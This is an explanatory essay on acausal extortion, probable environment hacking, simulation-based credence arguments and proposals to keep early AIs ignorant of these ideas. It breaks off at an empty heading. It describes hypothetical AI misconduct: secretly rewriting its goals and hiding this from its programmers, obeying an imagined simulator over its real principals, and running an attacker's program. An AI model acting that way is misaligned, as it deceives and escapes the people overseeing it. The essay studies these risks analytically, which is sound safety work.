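# Does the risk of acausal extortion justify restricting what AI systems know?

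## What is acausal extortion, and what restrictions on AI knowledge have been proposed?

Acausal extortion is a threat that works only through the target's own reasoning about an agent with which it has no contact. The threatener may be in a part of the universe from which no signal could ever reach the target. The target works out that such an agent might exist, what it would want and how it would punish a refusal, and then gives in. The idea grew out of decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, and out of speculation about AI systems that could model other minds in detail.

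Some researchers have proposed that developers keep an early AI from learning or thinking about acausal extortion. An early AI here means one that can already model other agents, but whose values and decision-making its developers cannot yet vouch for. Others argue that the threats are incoherent or too improbable to matter, or that an ignorant AI would be easier to exploit than an informed one. The dispute is about AIs because humans make poor targets. The forum post *Is acausal extortion possible?* gives the usual reason, which is that a human lacks the computing power to model a superintelligence closely enough for it to gain anything by keeping its side of a bargain. A commenter under *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agrees that such dealings between humans and AIs probably fail, but worries that this reassurance will no longer hold once advanced AI exists, whether or not its values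 are good.

### Threats, offers and acausal trade

A threat can resemble an offer. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on threats as a possible source of suffering on a very large scale, gives an example in which Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. If Bob pays, he has $9,000 and she has $11,000. If he refuses and she presses the button, he has nothing and she has $9,500. Both are better off if Bob pays than if Alice carries out her threat, just as both sides of an ordinary bargain are better off with the deal.

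An offer differs from a threat in where refusal leaves the other party relative to a baseline. In the earlier example, the baseline is that both have $10,000, as they would if Alice had never made her demand. Someone who refuses an offer stays at the baseline. If Alice tries to sell Bob a bicycle and he declines, he is no worse off than before. Someone who makes a threat proposes to push the target below the baseline unless it complies, and carrying out the threat usually harms the threatener too. The essay suggests that one possible baseline is whatever each agent would have done if it were simply maximising its own utility, but concedes that this notion is vague. A law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency is technically extortion against a pure egoist, who would by default walk past, yet most people gain from such a law and regard it as legitimate.

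In acausal extortion, Alice and Bob have no contact. Alice cannot tell Bob what she wants, show him the button or see whether he has paid. For the threat to work, Bob must infer that someone like Alice probably exists, guess her demand, and believe both that she would press the button if he refused and that she can predict his answer well enough to spare him if he would pay. The threat can fail at any of these steps.

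Acausal trade is the cooperative counterpart of acausal extortion, and researchers described it first. *Acausal trade*, an encyclopaedia entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion has taken place, describes two agents who each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, though neither can communicate with or affect the other. The entry traces the idea to a game devised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty players who cannot communicate may each ask for a billion dollars, which is paid only if exactly one of them asks. If all twenty reason alike, the best rule for each is to ask with a probability of one in twenty, which gives about a 38 per cent chance that exactly one does. Each player reaches that rule by treating their own reasoning as a guide to everyone else's, which Hofstadter called superrationality.

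Acausal trade does not assume that the parties are alike. Suppose that one agent values only time and another values only space, and that each may find itself in a region rich in either. An agent in a region that suits the other's goal might get, say, 1 unit of value from it, where the other could get 10. If the two kinds of region are equally likely, each agent expects 5.5 units when both pursue only their own goals, and 10 when each serves the other's goal in regions that suit it. No reputation, retaliation or court enforces the arrangement, so it holds only to the extent that each agent thinks the other likely to exist, can predict it well, and has enough to offer to make the exchange worthwhile for the other.

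Acausal extortion works like acausal trade, but with a threatened harm in place of the favour. The two are harder to tell apart than in face-to-face bargaining because neither party can observe what the other would have done by default. Suppose a distant agent would refrain from some cruelty in return for a concession. It is trading if it would have been cruel anyway and extorting otherwise, but the AI can judge this only from its own model of the agent. Any AI designed to accept acausal trades and ignore acausal threats faces this difficulty.

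### Newcomb's problem and the decision theories

Whether an agent should act on such reasoning depends on how it treats facts that correlate with its choice but aren't caused by it. Philosophers have argued about this since Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version in which an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already made her prediction and left. She put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind.

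Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best causal consequences. Nothing the agent does now can fill or empty the opaque box. If p is the chance that the million is there, the opaque box alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and both boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. A CDT agent therefore takes both. The predictor has usually foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so the agent leaves with $1,000.

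Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news about the world. If the agent takes only the opaque box, that box is 99 per cent likely to be full, so the expected payoff is $990,000. If the agent takes both boxes, the opaque box is only 1 per cent likely to be full, so the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box. In the terminology of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, EDT weights payoffs by conditional probabilities, while CDT weights the same payoffs by causal probabilities.

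Under logical decision theories, an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of every instance of its decision procedure. Functional decision theory (FDT), the version Yudkowsky and Soares defend, also recommends taking one box. Its calculations give the same totals as EDT's, but for a different reason. Because the predictor has an accurate model of the agent, the prediction and the choice match without either causing the other, just as two calculators on opposite sides of the globe show the same answer to the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence.

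If V is the value of the outcome, an EDT agent picks the act a with the highest E(V | a), the expected value given that it does a. A CDT agent picks the act with the highest E(V | do(a)), where "do" means setting the act by hand in a model of the world and recomputing only what the act causally affects. An FDT agent instead sets the output of its own decision function and recomputes everything that depends on that output, including other agents' predictions of it.

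EDT and FDT differ when a correlation involves no prediction. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. In the standard version of EDT, an agent abstains because smoking would be evidence of cancer. An FDT agent smokes because the lesion does not depend on a model of the agent.

A further property, updatelessness, means acting on the policy one would have chosen before learning one's present information. In a variant of Newcomb's problem that isolates this property, both boxes are transparent and the agent can see that both are full. The predictor put in the million only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 even after seeing this. CDT and EDT agents take everything, because they can already see the million. An updateless agent leaves the $1,000. Judged in advance, the policy of leaving it yields about $990,000 on average and the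 policy of taking it about $11,000, because agents who would take it hardly ever find the million. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act beforehand, it is rational to behave as though one had. Many philosophers find this hard to accept when the agent can see the money, and the little academic discussion FDT drew in its first years was largely critical.

Decision theories also disagree about how to respond to a distant threat. A CDT agent has no reason to comply, because its choice cannot causally affect what a distant agent does, unless it suspects that it is a copy being simulated by the threatener, in which case refusing could cause its punishment. An EDT agent may comply if refusal would be evidence of punishment to come. Under logical decision theories, the dependence between the target's choice and the threatener's can favour the target. *Factors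 of extortion scenarios* argues that an agent should refuse if refusing makes it sufficiently likely that the threatener foresaw the refusal and never made the threat, and that an updateless agent might disregard evidence that a particular threat is credible.

None of this settles what a real system would do, partly because FDT is incomplete. Its equations require a map of which things in the world depend on the agent's decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares describe deriving that map from observation as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. The map is easy to draw for a predictor in the next room, but nobody has shown how to draw it for an alien intelligence that the AI knows only by conjecture.

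### From Roko's basilisk to proposals about AI

Public discussion began in July 2010, when a LessWrong user called Roko argued that an otherwise benevolent future AI might punish people who had foreseen the risks of its era but had not given everything they could to reduce them. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* recounts that commenters broadly rejected the argument and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. The ban mostly drew more attention to the argument.

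In his angry reply to Roko, Yudkowsky had already proposed a restriction, though for people rather than AI systems. He wrote that a distant agent has a motive to carry out blackmail only if its target thinks about it in enough detail, so the target should not do so, and should leave any worthwhile acausal trade to a future AI with trustworthy values. In 2014 he added that, as far as he knew, nobody on Earth knew enough to make themselves a target even if they tried. He also explained that he had considered Roko's own scenario obviously wrong and had worried about the wider class of variants. LessWrong's account therefore does not support the popular story that he banned the post because he believed it.

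Yudkowsky applied a similar rule to machines in *Modeling distant superintelligences*, a page on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the goals their designers intend). He argues that developers should not want an AI to model alien civilisations that might contain superintelligences or simulators unless they are extremely confident that the AI is robust and shares their values. He lists four dangers. The AI might simulate a hostile superintelligence so well that the simulated agent breaks out and takes over the AI. It might come to expect that a distant power is probably simulating it, and so mistake that power's wishes for the truth about its surroundings, a danger close to what the field calls probable environment hacking. It might reason that a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of a powerful AI with a worthless goal, will do something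 terrible unless the AI immediately rewrites its own goals to favour paperclips and hides the change from its programmers. It might also model an alien civilisation closely enough to create sapient beings inside its own computation and wrong them, which Yudkowsky calls mindcrime.

Only the paperclip case is extortion in the strict sense. A proof that acausal threats never work would therefore not remove the other three dangers, and a restriction meant only to stop extortion might not need to be as broad as the one Yudkowsky recommends. He recommends that developers work out how to design the first AI so that it "does not think about aliens, period". He argues that no known task requires an AI to think about distant superintelligences, unless it is a "Sovereign", his term for a system that acts on the world at large by its own judgement. He also admits that the design would have to counter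 a natural tendency, since a capable AI would wonder about aliens when it considered, for instance, why humanity has seen no sign of any.

Yudkowsky also writes on the page that the scenario is not dangerous to the extent that an agent cannot model a dangerous mind or consider logical decision theories in the first place. This exception may not cover the language models of the 2020s. Those trained on large amounts of internet text have probably already been exposed to the main ideas, and how well they can reason with those ideas is an empirical question.

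The first published objection is a comment directly below the proposal on Arbital. The commenter found the danger of simulating a hostile superintelligence "really unconcerning". He argued that an AI would have reason to speculate about aliens that deeply only if AI development on Earth were going extremely slowly. An AI with that much computing power would also be thinking about how to think, so developers would need it to judge its own robustness correctly anyway. He added that people who warn of AI risk should hold strange-sounding concerns to a higher standard of proof, or audiences will dismiss the well-founded ones too. A reply to him narrowed the proposal to AIs limited by their preferences rather than their ability. Such an AI could do far more than its goals lead it to do, so it might host something smaller than itself but hostile and without such limits. On that reading, developers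 who do not build this type of AI have less reason to adopt the restriction.

Chi Nguyen, Emery Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld, who study acausal interactions, made a more recent proposal in an application for money on Manifund, a funding platform. The application is undated, but its contents place it after 2023. Among possible later projects, it lists work to "prevent aligned AIs from learning and/or revealing harmful information related to acausal interactions". Its one example is mild, a policy for how AI systems should handle users' requests about the relevant areas. The three were not asking for money for this work. Their main aim was close to the reverse, to make AI systems better at decision theory and less inclined to causal decision theory by accident, partly because they expect poor reasoners to be easier to exploit. They treat some acausal information as hazardous and competence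 in the subject as protection, and see no conflict between the two, so it would be a mistake to cite them as advocates of keeping AI systems ignorant.

Since 2023, some people have advocated a broader cut that would remove from the training data whatever could teach a model about its own workings and the methods developers use to audit it. The crude version drops LessWrong, the Alignment Forum (a related site for technical work) and the machine-learning papers on the main preprint server. The aim is to prevent deception, since a misaligned model would need to know that it is in training and what its overseers look for in order to pass its tests deceptively. The argument doesn't involve acausal threats, but much of the writing on acausal extortion is on those same forums, so the cut would remove a good deal of it. Advocates would also allow developers to restore some of the material later,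 once they had reason to trust the model. Yudkowsky's exception for a robust and well-aligned AI has the same effect, so both proposals concern when a model learns the material as much as what it learns.

### Four levels of restriction

"Restricting what an AI knows" thus covers measures that differ greatly in their reach and drawbacks. The lightest is an answer policy, which restricts what a model says rather than what it knows. A developer trains or instructs the model to respond in a certain way when users raise acausal threats, for example by declining some requests or by explaining the topic without constructing new threats. Nguyen, Cooper and Oesterheld give this example. Such a policy could protect an anxious user, or stop a model from spreading a dangerous refinement of the idea. It would have little effect on an AI that reasons privately about acausal threats while doing other work,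 which is the case Yudkowsky has in mind.

A stricter option is to filter pretraining data, which means removing documents or passages on a topic before a model is first trained. A narrow filter would remove texts that describe acausal extortion itself, such as the basilisk and its retellings, forum threads about blackmail by distant agents, and perhaps fiction on the theme. Researchers have tried filtering weapons-related material, for example in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which deals with knowledge relevant to biological threats, and Anthropic has tested its own filters on harmful content. But a narrow filter would leave in texts about Newcomb's problem, simulations and ordinary blackmail, the ideas from which Roko assembled his argument in 2010.

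That is why someone might want a broad filter, which would remove decision theory and simulation arguments generally. It fits Yudkowsky's remark that an agent unable to consider logical decision theories is in no danger from acausal extortion. But a broad filter would remove far more useful knowledge than a narrower one. Newcomb's problem is part of mainstream philosophy, and the prisoner's dilemma, which raises the same difficulty whenever two players reason alike, is used throughout economics, biology and political science. No one appears to have published a plan for a broad filter aimed specifically at acausal extortion. The closest is the 2023 proposal about alignment and machine-learning research, which would not remove philosophy journals or economics textbooks.

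The most restrictive measure is epistemic exclusion, which means designing an AI so that it never thinks about a given question. A filtered model lacks certain texts but may infer their contents, whereas an AI with an epistemic exclusion is supposed to avoid the question even when its own reasoning leads towards it. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, a forum essay that credits the idea to Yudkowsky, considers it in the setting he intended, where a first superintelligence performs one bounded task, such as making two strawberries identical down to their cells, while its builders practise alignment on it. The essay argues against the idea, predicting that such an AI would notice the block, suspect that a distant power had planted it, and remove it. Nobody has built an exclusion of this kind, and Yudkowsky's page on the problem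 offers no method.

As of October 2026, web searches had found no public sign that any AI developer had adopted a measure aimed at acausal extortion at any of the four levels. The searches covered developers' policies on acausal trade, information hazards and Roko's basilisk, the filtering of such topics from pretraining data, and epistemic exclusion.

One apparent exception is a policy clause that an OpenAI model probably invented. In August 2025, a user asked one of OpenAI's open-weight models for a limerick about Roko's basilisk and read the model's reasoning. *OpenAI OSS Model Policy Contains Directions on Rokos Basilisk* (busssard, 2025) reports that the reasoning referred to a policy clause on "the Roko's Basilisk (or any other basilisk)". The wording of the supposed clause changes from one line of the reasoning to the next, as one would expect if the model were inventing it, and nobody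 has confirmed that the clause exists.

The public record also doesn't rule out unpublished rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's published account of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI states that the public version may leave out some details, though it describes that version as fully consistent with the behaviour it intends. A developer might well omit an instruction on so obscure a topic, and could just as easily filter training data without announcing it.

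## How could a distant agent extort an AI, and could the AI know what it wanted?

Keeping an AI ignorant of acausal extortion makes sense only if a distant agent could use that knowledge against it. The most detailed account of how this might happen is Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, a companion to the page where Yudkowsky proposed that early AIs should not think about aliens. It describes probable environment hacking, in which a distant agent runs many simulated copies of an AI to change what the AI takes to be its most likely surroundings.

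### How probable environment hacking works

An AI has to infer the causes of what it senses. If text arrives through its keyboard input, the obvious explanation is that its programmers are typing. Suppose a superintelligence in some unreachable part of the universe runs many simulations, each containing a copy of this AI that receives the same text. The copies don't have to be exact, as long as the AI cannot tell by examining itself whether it is one of them. An AI that suspects this faces indexical uncertainty, which means it doesn't know which of several indistinguishable observers it is. Because the copies far outnumber the original, it concludes that it is probably a copy and that the text probably comes from the simulator. It then tries to please the simulator instead of its programmers.

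No signal passes between the AI and the distant agent. As Arbital points out, the immediate damage comes from the AI's own model of that agent. The simulations matter because an accurate model would lead the AI to expect them. A distant agent that follows a logical decision theory can therefore treat its decision to run the simulations as settling what the AI predicts, much as the chooser in Newcomb's problem can treat taking one box as settling the predictor's forecast. Simulating a young AI would also take few resources compared with what the AI and its successors might one day control, which could include every region that a spacecraft from Earth could reach. The distant agent would save even those resources if the AI expected simulations that didn't exist.

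Three conditions must hold for the attack to succeed by default. First, the AI must reason about the causes of its sense data by what Arbital calls naturalized induction, or something similar. Such an AI treats itself as a physical process in the world, so it considers the possibility that it is running inside somebody's simulation. Second, it must believe that distant superintelligences probably use logical decision theories and care what happens in the part of the universe the AI can affect. Third, its goals must be ones that a change in its beliefs about its surroundings can redirect. An AI that wants to do what its programmers really mean meets this condition, because its goal depends on who it thinks the programmers are.

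The idea began as a way for humans to restrain AI. In 2007 Rolf Nelson suggested that people might deter a rogue AI by convincing it that it could be in a simulation designed to discourage hostile behaviour. His blog page *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) lists what would make an AI immune. It might destroy the world before considering simulations, or its way of reasoning might lead it to reject the idea. It might hold as an axiom that its world is real, either because its makers built that in or because an evolutionary process produced the axiom for its usefulness. It might create many copies of itself. Its goals might refer only to things outside any simulation, or include a rule against yielding to any manipulation.

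Nelson considered the first four irrational in the sense that AIs in this position would, on average, achieve more of their goals if they accepted that they might be in a simulation. He thought his scheme was unlikely to work but worth considering, given the stakes. A developer who fears distant agents can read the list as a set of possible defences, since whatever would make an AI immune to a human threatener would also help protect it from an alien one.

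### One original and a million copies

Suppose an AI has been copied a million times, and the original and all the copies have the same memories and present experience. If the AI considers itself equally likely to be any of them, its credence (degree of belief) that it is the original is 1 in 1,000,001, so it is 99.9999 per cent confident that it is a copy.

Suppose the AI believes that the simulator wants it to hand over its resources to some project. If it is the original, complying costs it c units of whatever it values. If it is a copy, it has nothing real to hand over, so complying costs nothing, but refusing brings a punishment of 1 unit. Complying has the higher expected value when

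(1,000,000 ÷ 1,000,001) × 1 > (1 ÷ 1,000,001) × c,

which holds whenever c is below 1,000,000. An AI that reasons this way would, as the original, give up 999,999 units to avoid losing a single unit as a copy.

The calculation assumes that the AI is certain the copies exist, but an AI on Earth could at most think it possible. Arbital's *Of simulations and inductive definitions*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives two formulas that allow for this doubt. Let N be the number of copies and r the chance that anyone is running them. An AI might compare the expected number of copies, rN, with the one original, which makes its credence in being a copy rN ÷ (rN + 1). Or it might multiply the chance that the copies exist, r, by the chance that it is one of them if they do, N ÷ (N + 1), which gives rN ÷ (N + 1). With a million copies and a punishment of 1 unit, the results are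 as follows.

| Chance that the copies exist | Credence in being a copy, by expected number | Highest cost worth paying | Credence in being a copy, settling the chance first | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 99.9999% | 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.0000001% | 0.000000001 |

Under the first formula, a distant agent can overcome the AI's doubts by running more copies. With enough copies, even an AI that thinks the whole story has one chance in a thousand of being true ends up almost sure that it is a copy. Under the second formula, the AI's credence that it is a copy can never rise above r, and a trillion copies would have hardly more effect than a million.

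But the second formula protects the AI less if the chance that copies exist depends on what the AI is disposed to do. In an example from Christiano's essay, an AI manages a user's computer by predicting what the user would do, and on 1 per cent of occasions the user decides instead. A message arrives urging the AI to run a program that would start N copies of the AI from its present state. Inside that program, another program would take the user's place and always answer "run it". According to the message, there is a small chance, ε, that such an attack is already under way. A real user would delete the message. But the more inclined the AI is to run the program, the more likely it is that copies exist and that the "user" whose answer it is predicting is the attacker's stand-in. With a million copies and an ε of 1 in 10,000, the AI runs the program about 99 per cent of the time even under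 the second formula. In general, either formula leaves the AI vulnerable to this kind of attack once N is much larger than 1 ÷ ε.

The distant case may have a similar loop. A distant agent has reason to copy an AI only if that AI is disposed to give in, so a compliant AI has more reason than a stubborn one to suspect that it is a copy.

### A changed belief or a threatened loss

In Christiano's example, the AI runs the program although nobody has threatened it. Its belief about whose decisions it is imitating has changed, and it believes that this person would want it to run the program. A distant agent might manipulate an AI in the same way. The AI would still faithfully serve whoever is at the keyboard, but would now think that this is probably the simulator.

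The other route is an ordinary threat. The AI keeps its own goals and still knows what its programmers want, but it expects the simulator to punish it for refusing. This works only if the simulator has power over something the AI values. An AI that cares about its survival or its reward signal is easy to threaten, because whoever runs a simulation can switch off a copy or set its reward to any value. An AI that cares only about the number of paperclips outside any simulation has nothing to lose inside one, so the simulator would have to reward or punish it in the outer world.

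Matolcsi (2024) shows how that might work in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, a proposal for protecting humanity. He imagines that a future human civilisation solves the alignment problem and then simulates AIs that have just seized power from their makers. If such an AI leaves the simulated humans alone, the civilisation gives it ten real planets. An AI on the real Earth can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. By sparing the humans, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it isn't. If s is its credence that it is simulated, sparing them is the better bet when 10s is greater than 1 − s, or when s is above about 9 per cent. Matolcsi regards this as an offer and not a threat, since an AI that refuses still gets a server to run on. A less scrupulous simulator could instead threaten to destroy ten planets' worth of paperclips,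 and the calculation would be the same.

The two routes call for different defences. The first could still work on an AI with a firm policy of never yielding to threats, because the AI would not see itself as yielding to anything. Removing texts about blackmail from its training data would not help much either, because its mistake is about where it is and whom it serves. Only the second route is strictly extortion, though both start with the AI concluding that it is probably a copy.

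### Whether an AI should weight its copies equally

Adam Elga defended that conclusion in his 2004 paper *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. In his example, Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon when the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never lies, sends him a message. The Force tells him that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of his base. The duplicate is having exactly the same experiences, including reading this message, and will be tortured unless it surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think he is equally likely to be the duplicate or the original, and should therefore surrender.

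Elga limits his principle to observers who exist in the same possible world and have indistinguishable experiences. He rejects as absurd the stronger claim that a person should give equal credence to being a brain in a vat in some merely possible world. An AI could use the principle to divide its confidence between being the original and being one of the copies if the copies exist, but not to work out how likely they are to exist.

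Elga supports this claim with a series of thought experiments. Researchers toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads, and duplicate a sleeping man whichever way it lands. In the crucial version, only the original wakes if the coin landed heads, and only the duplicate wakes if it landed tails. Elga argues that whoever wakes should still put the chance of heads at 10 per cent, because he has learned nothing about the coin. Together with some uncontroversial premises, this implies that a man who wakes in the simpler case, where both wake, should think it equally likely that he is the original or the duplicate.

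Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, find this argument circular. If the man would have been 90 per cent confident of being the original had both woken, then learning that only one has woken should move his credence in heads to (0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), which is 50 per cent. It stays at 10 per cent only if he already thought the two identities equally likely, which is what Elga set out to prove. Azhar and colleagues find no inconsistency in starting from 90 per cent or any other figure, though they think equal weighting is reasonable for someone with no grounds to favour either identity. Elga told them by email that the argument could avoid circularity by treating the 10 per cent step as an independently appealing premise, but they do not share his view of its appeal.

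Weatherson (2005) argues in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?* that principles like Elga's confuse risk with uncertainty. A person who knows how a coin is weighted faces a risk and has good reason to assign a particular probability. A person who wonders whether he is a duplicate may have no such reason, and Weatherson suggests that a range of credences might suit him better than a single number. An AI that followed this advice could not complete the calculation for the million copies, because complying would be better at one end of its range and refusing would be better at the other.

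Given the arguments so far, equal weighting is therefore permissible but not required. Developers could train an AI to be confident that it is the original without making it incoherent. In June 2015, in comments on the Arbital page, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether this training would make the AI wrong.

Christiano (2015), in *We can imagine two regimes*, distinguishes a mild form of the problem from a severe one. In the mild form, the AI makes a few errors because it thinks it may be in a simulation, people correct them, and the damage is limited. Even this places heavy demands on the design, because the same error can occur at once in every system that predicts in the same way and can last until a human intervenes. In the severe form, the AI is perhaps 99.999 per cent sure that it is in a simulation and might make tens of thousands of errors. Christiano classes this as a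 failure of learning, because an AI that has predicted a hundred times that it would turn out to be in a simulation, and has been wrong every time, should have learned from those errors.

Ordinary evidence can in principle reverse even an extreme belief quickly. Suppose the odds are a million to one in favour of being a copy, and each uneventful day is half as likely inside a simulation as outside one. Each such day halves the odds, so they are about even after twenty days.

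Yudkowsky replied to Christiano by questioning whether the AI would be wrong to believe that it is probably a copy. If the AI can be hacked only when it correctly forecasts that distant agents are running millions of copies, then distant agents have a reason to run them, and simulating an AI at such an early stage takes very few resources. The AI's belief would then be accurate, and a safeguard that removes only false beliefs would leave it in place.

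The two positions give different answers when a simulator faithfully reproduces the AI's whole history and interferes only once, at an important decision. Until then, the copies and the original have the same experiences, so an uneventful past is no evidence about which one the AI is. They all remember a hundred failed predictions of interference, but for a million copies the next prediction comes true. An AI that counts observers will therefore disregard that record, while one that trusts whichever way of predicting has worked best will keep assuming that it is the original, an assumption that is correct for the original on Earth.

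Christiano, who also doubts that developers could stop a sophisticated AI from considering such scenarios, defends the second kind of AI. Apparently in answer to Yudkowsky, he argues that giving every observer equal weight is itself the critical learning failure, and that calling the resulting beliefs "true" or "false" takes too much philosophy for granted. He cites AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that performs about as well in the long run as any computable predictor. A few quite simple predictors reject the simulation argument, so AIXI must give them some weight. This would limit its confidence that it is being simulated, though Christiano leaves open whether it would put the chance at 50 per cent or 99.999 per cent. He expects existing machine-learning techniques to have a similar limit.

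A limit of this kind greatly reduces what an extorter can demand. Suppose an AI always assigns at least 10 per cent probability to its world being what it seems. However many copies a distant agent runs, the AI will then give up at most 9 units to avoid a punishment of 1 unit. The AI that weighted everyone equally would have given up nearly a million.

However, AIXI is itself open to a related form of influence. It relies on the Solomonoff prior, which treats whatever the AI observes as the output of an unknown computer program and gives more weight to shorter programs. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a post on LessWrong, argues that many short programs would generate entire universes, some containing intelligent beings with preferences. These beings would have an incentive to alter their own simulations to shift the prior's predictions. Simulators could then influence an AI even if it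 never counted its copies. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* begins with a doubt that Yudkowsky raised in another form. If a sound method of reasoning takes the simulators seriously, perhaps humans should too, and then it is odd to call their influence an attack. The post later gives up part of that scepticism.

No one in these exchanges had tested a real system. A trained AI may not follow either rule consistently, and its developers could influence which one it learns.

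### The unknown demand

An AI that accepts all this and believes it is a copy still has to work out what the simulator wants. A commenter on LessWrong explained the difficulty by imagining an AI on Earth called TOM and a distant superintelligence called EGBERT, which has made a trillion copies of TOM. EGBERT can send messages to the copies but not to TOM. A copy that receives a message knows that it is a copy, so it is no longer in the same situation as TOM. Having that copy obey doesn't help EGBERT, which already controls everything in the simulation and wanted something done on Earth. To keep the copies identical to TOM, EGBERT has to leave them as ignorant of what it wants as TOM is.

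In the best-known examples of the attack, a message tells the victim what the extorter wants. The Philosophy Defense Force can reach Dr. Evil's real base as well as the replica, so he and his duplicate read the same demand. In *Of simulations and inductive definitions*, the message appears on the user's real computer and names the program to run. The essay concedes that a future civilisation without causal contact would be at a disadvantage, but suggests that this would make little quantitative difference. That may be true of the number of copies, but it is harder to believe of the demand, because without the message the AI would not have known there was a program to run.

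An AI would have to deduce a distant agent's demand from general knowledge about superintelligences. Some of what they want is easy to guess, because almost any agent would rather survive and almost any goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy. But a distant agent can never collect resources from Earth. It gains only if the AI uses them locally to make whatever the agent values for its own sake, which is the hardest part to guess.

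The simulator has a similar problem, since it must choose which possible AIs to copy. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher whose objections Matolcsi quotes and answers, describes this problem for human civilisations that survive and want to bargain for those that don't. The survivors could not easily discover which AI had killed their counterparts or what it wanted. If a simulator had to spread a million copies over a billion equally plausible AIs, each AI would have only a one in a thousand chance of being copied.

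Matolcsi replies that the objection does not apply to his scheme, because the simulators do not need to copy the real AI exactly. Their simulations need only be convincing enough that no young AI, real or simulated, can tell which kind it is. This is plausible, but it weakens the case for equal weighting, because Elga's principle applies only to observers whose experiences are indistinguishable. An AI that remembers its own developers and training has different experiences from a simulated AI that remembers others. It may still suspect that it is in a simulation, but under the strict principle it no longer has to give each of those other AIs the same weight as itself.

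### Rival simulators

The commenter who invented TOM and EGBERT also objected that a universe large enough to contain EGBERT would presumably contain EGBERT-2, EGBERT-3 and a vast number of others, with contradictory plans for TOM. Elga had noticed a similar problem on a smaller scale. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base in advance with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as himself and each due to be tortured if it *did* surrender. The Force could have responded with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga admits he is uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth should depend on such a race.

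An AI has less reason to obey any one agent when others make rival demands. Suppose a thousand distant agents each run a million copies of an AI. Each agent wants a different thing and will impose a punishment of 1 unit if it doesn't get it, and the AI can satisfy only one of them. The AI can be even more certain that it is a copy than it could with a single simulator, but the chance that any particular agent is running it is only about one in a thousand. Obeying a single simulator avoided an almost certain loss of 1 unit, whereas obeying any one of the thousand avoids an expected loss of only 0.001 units. If obeying makes the AI even 0.01 units worse off wherever it is, perhaps through wasted computing time, it loses ten times as much as it can expect to save.

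Demands that directly oppose one another cancel out. Suppose 501 of the agents want the AI to expand into space and 499 want it to stay at home. Staying at home carries an expected punishment of 0.501 units and expanding one of 0.499, so the threats give the AI a net incentive of only 0.002 units to expand. If the agents were evenly divided, the AI could ignore them all.

The objection from rivals doesn't fully protect an AI that gives all its copies equal weight. A thousand simulators with a million copies each make a billion copies, so the original's interests lose weight in the calculation as fast as any single demand. If obedience harms only the original, such an AI should still be willing to give up as many as a million units to satisfy one agent out of the thousand, because 0.001 × 1,000,000,000 is 1,000,000. The objection works much better combined with Christiano's limit on confidence.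 An AI that always keeps 10 per cent confidence that it is the original would give up as many as 9 units to satisfy a lone simulator, but no more than 0.009 to satisfy any one of a thousand rivals. Without such a limit, the AI has to rely on the demands cancelling almost perfectly, and nobody has shown that they would.

Defenders of the scenario answer that some demands are far more predictable than others. Matolcsi accepts that his proposal could fail because there are many possible simulators, but he doubts that many are as plausible as the one he has in mind. An AI that has just taken over the Earth would naturally ask who might want to simulate that moment, and the descendants of a successful human civilisation are an obvious answer. Their main wish would obviously be for the AI to leave people alive. He compares guessing their other wishes to predicting what human overseers will approve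 of, which an AI must do throughout training.

Matolcsi also wrote his post partly so that a future AI would read it and count it as evidence of what human simulators would want. The simulators would then not need to send the AI a message, because the real AI and its simulated counterparts share a past, or at least have similar ones, and any demand written down in that past reaches all of them. Aliens could not convey a demand this way, but a hostile successor to human civilisation could, and Matolcsi accepts that unaligned AIs from Earth might also run simulations of the AI.

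Other writers on LessWrong have suggested how aliens' demands might become predictable. If civilisations tend to make the same mistakes when they build AI, many of their superintelligences may have similar values, and the largest group might outweigh the rest. Simulators with different goals might also settle independently on the same request, such as asking the AI to estimate what the whole population of simulators wants and serve the average. The AI could guess one shared request more easily than many separate ones. Game theorists call such a request a Schelling point, a choice people converge on without communicating because it stands out.

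These suggestions require the AI to estimate what kinds of distant superintelligences exist and how many there are of each. A mature superintelligence might manage this, but an early AI almost certainly could not, and its simulators would know that. They would have little to gain from threatening a system that couldn't discover what they wanted. The remaining danger is that an early AI might think of one simulator, overlook the others, and obey a demand it had largely made up.

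### Norms in place of single threats

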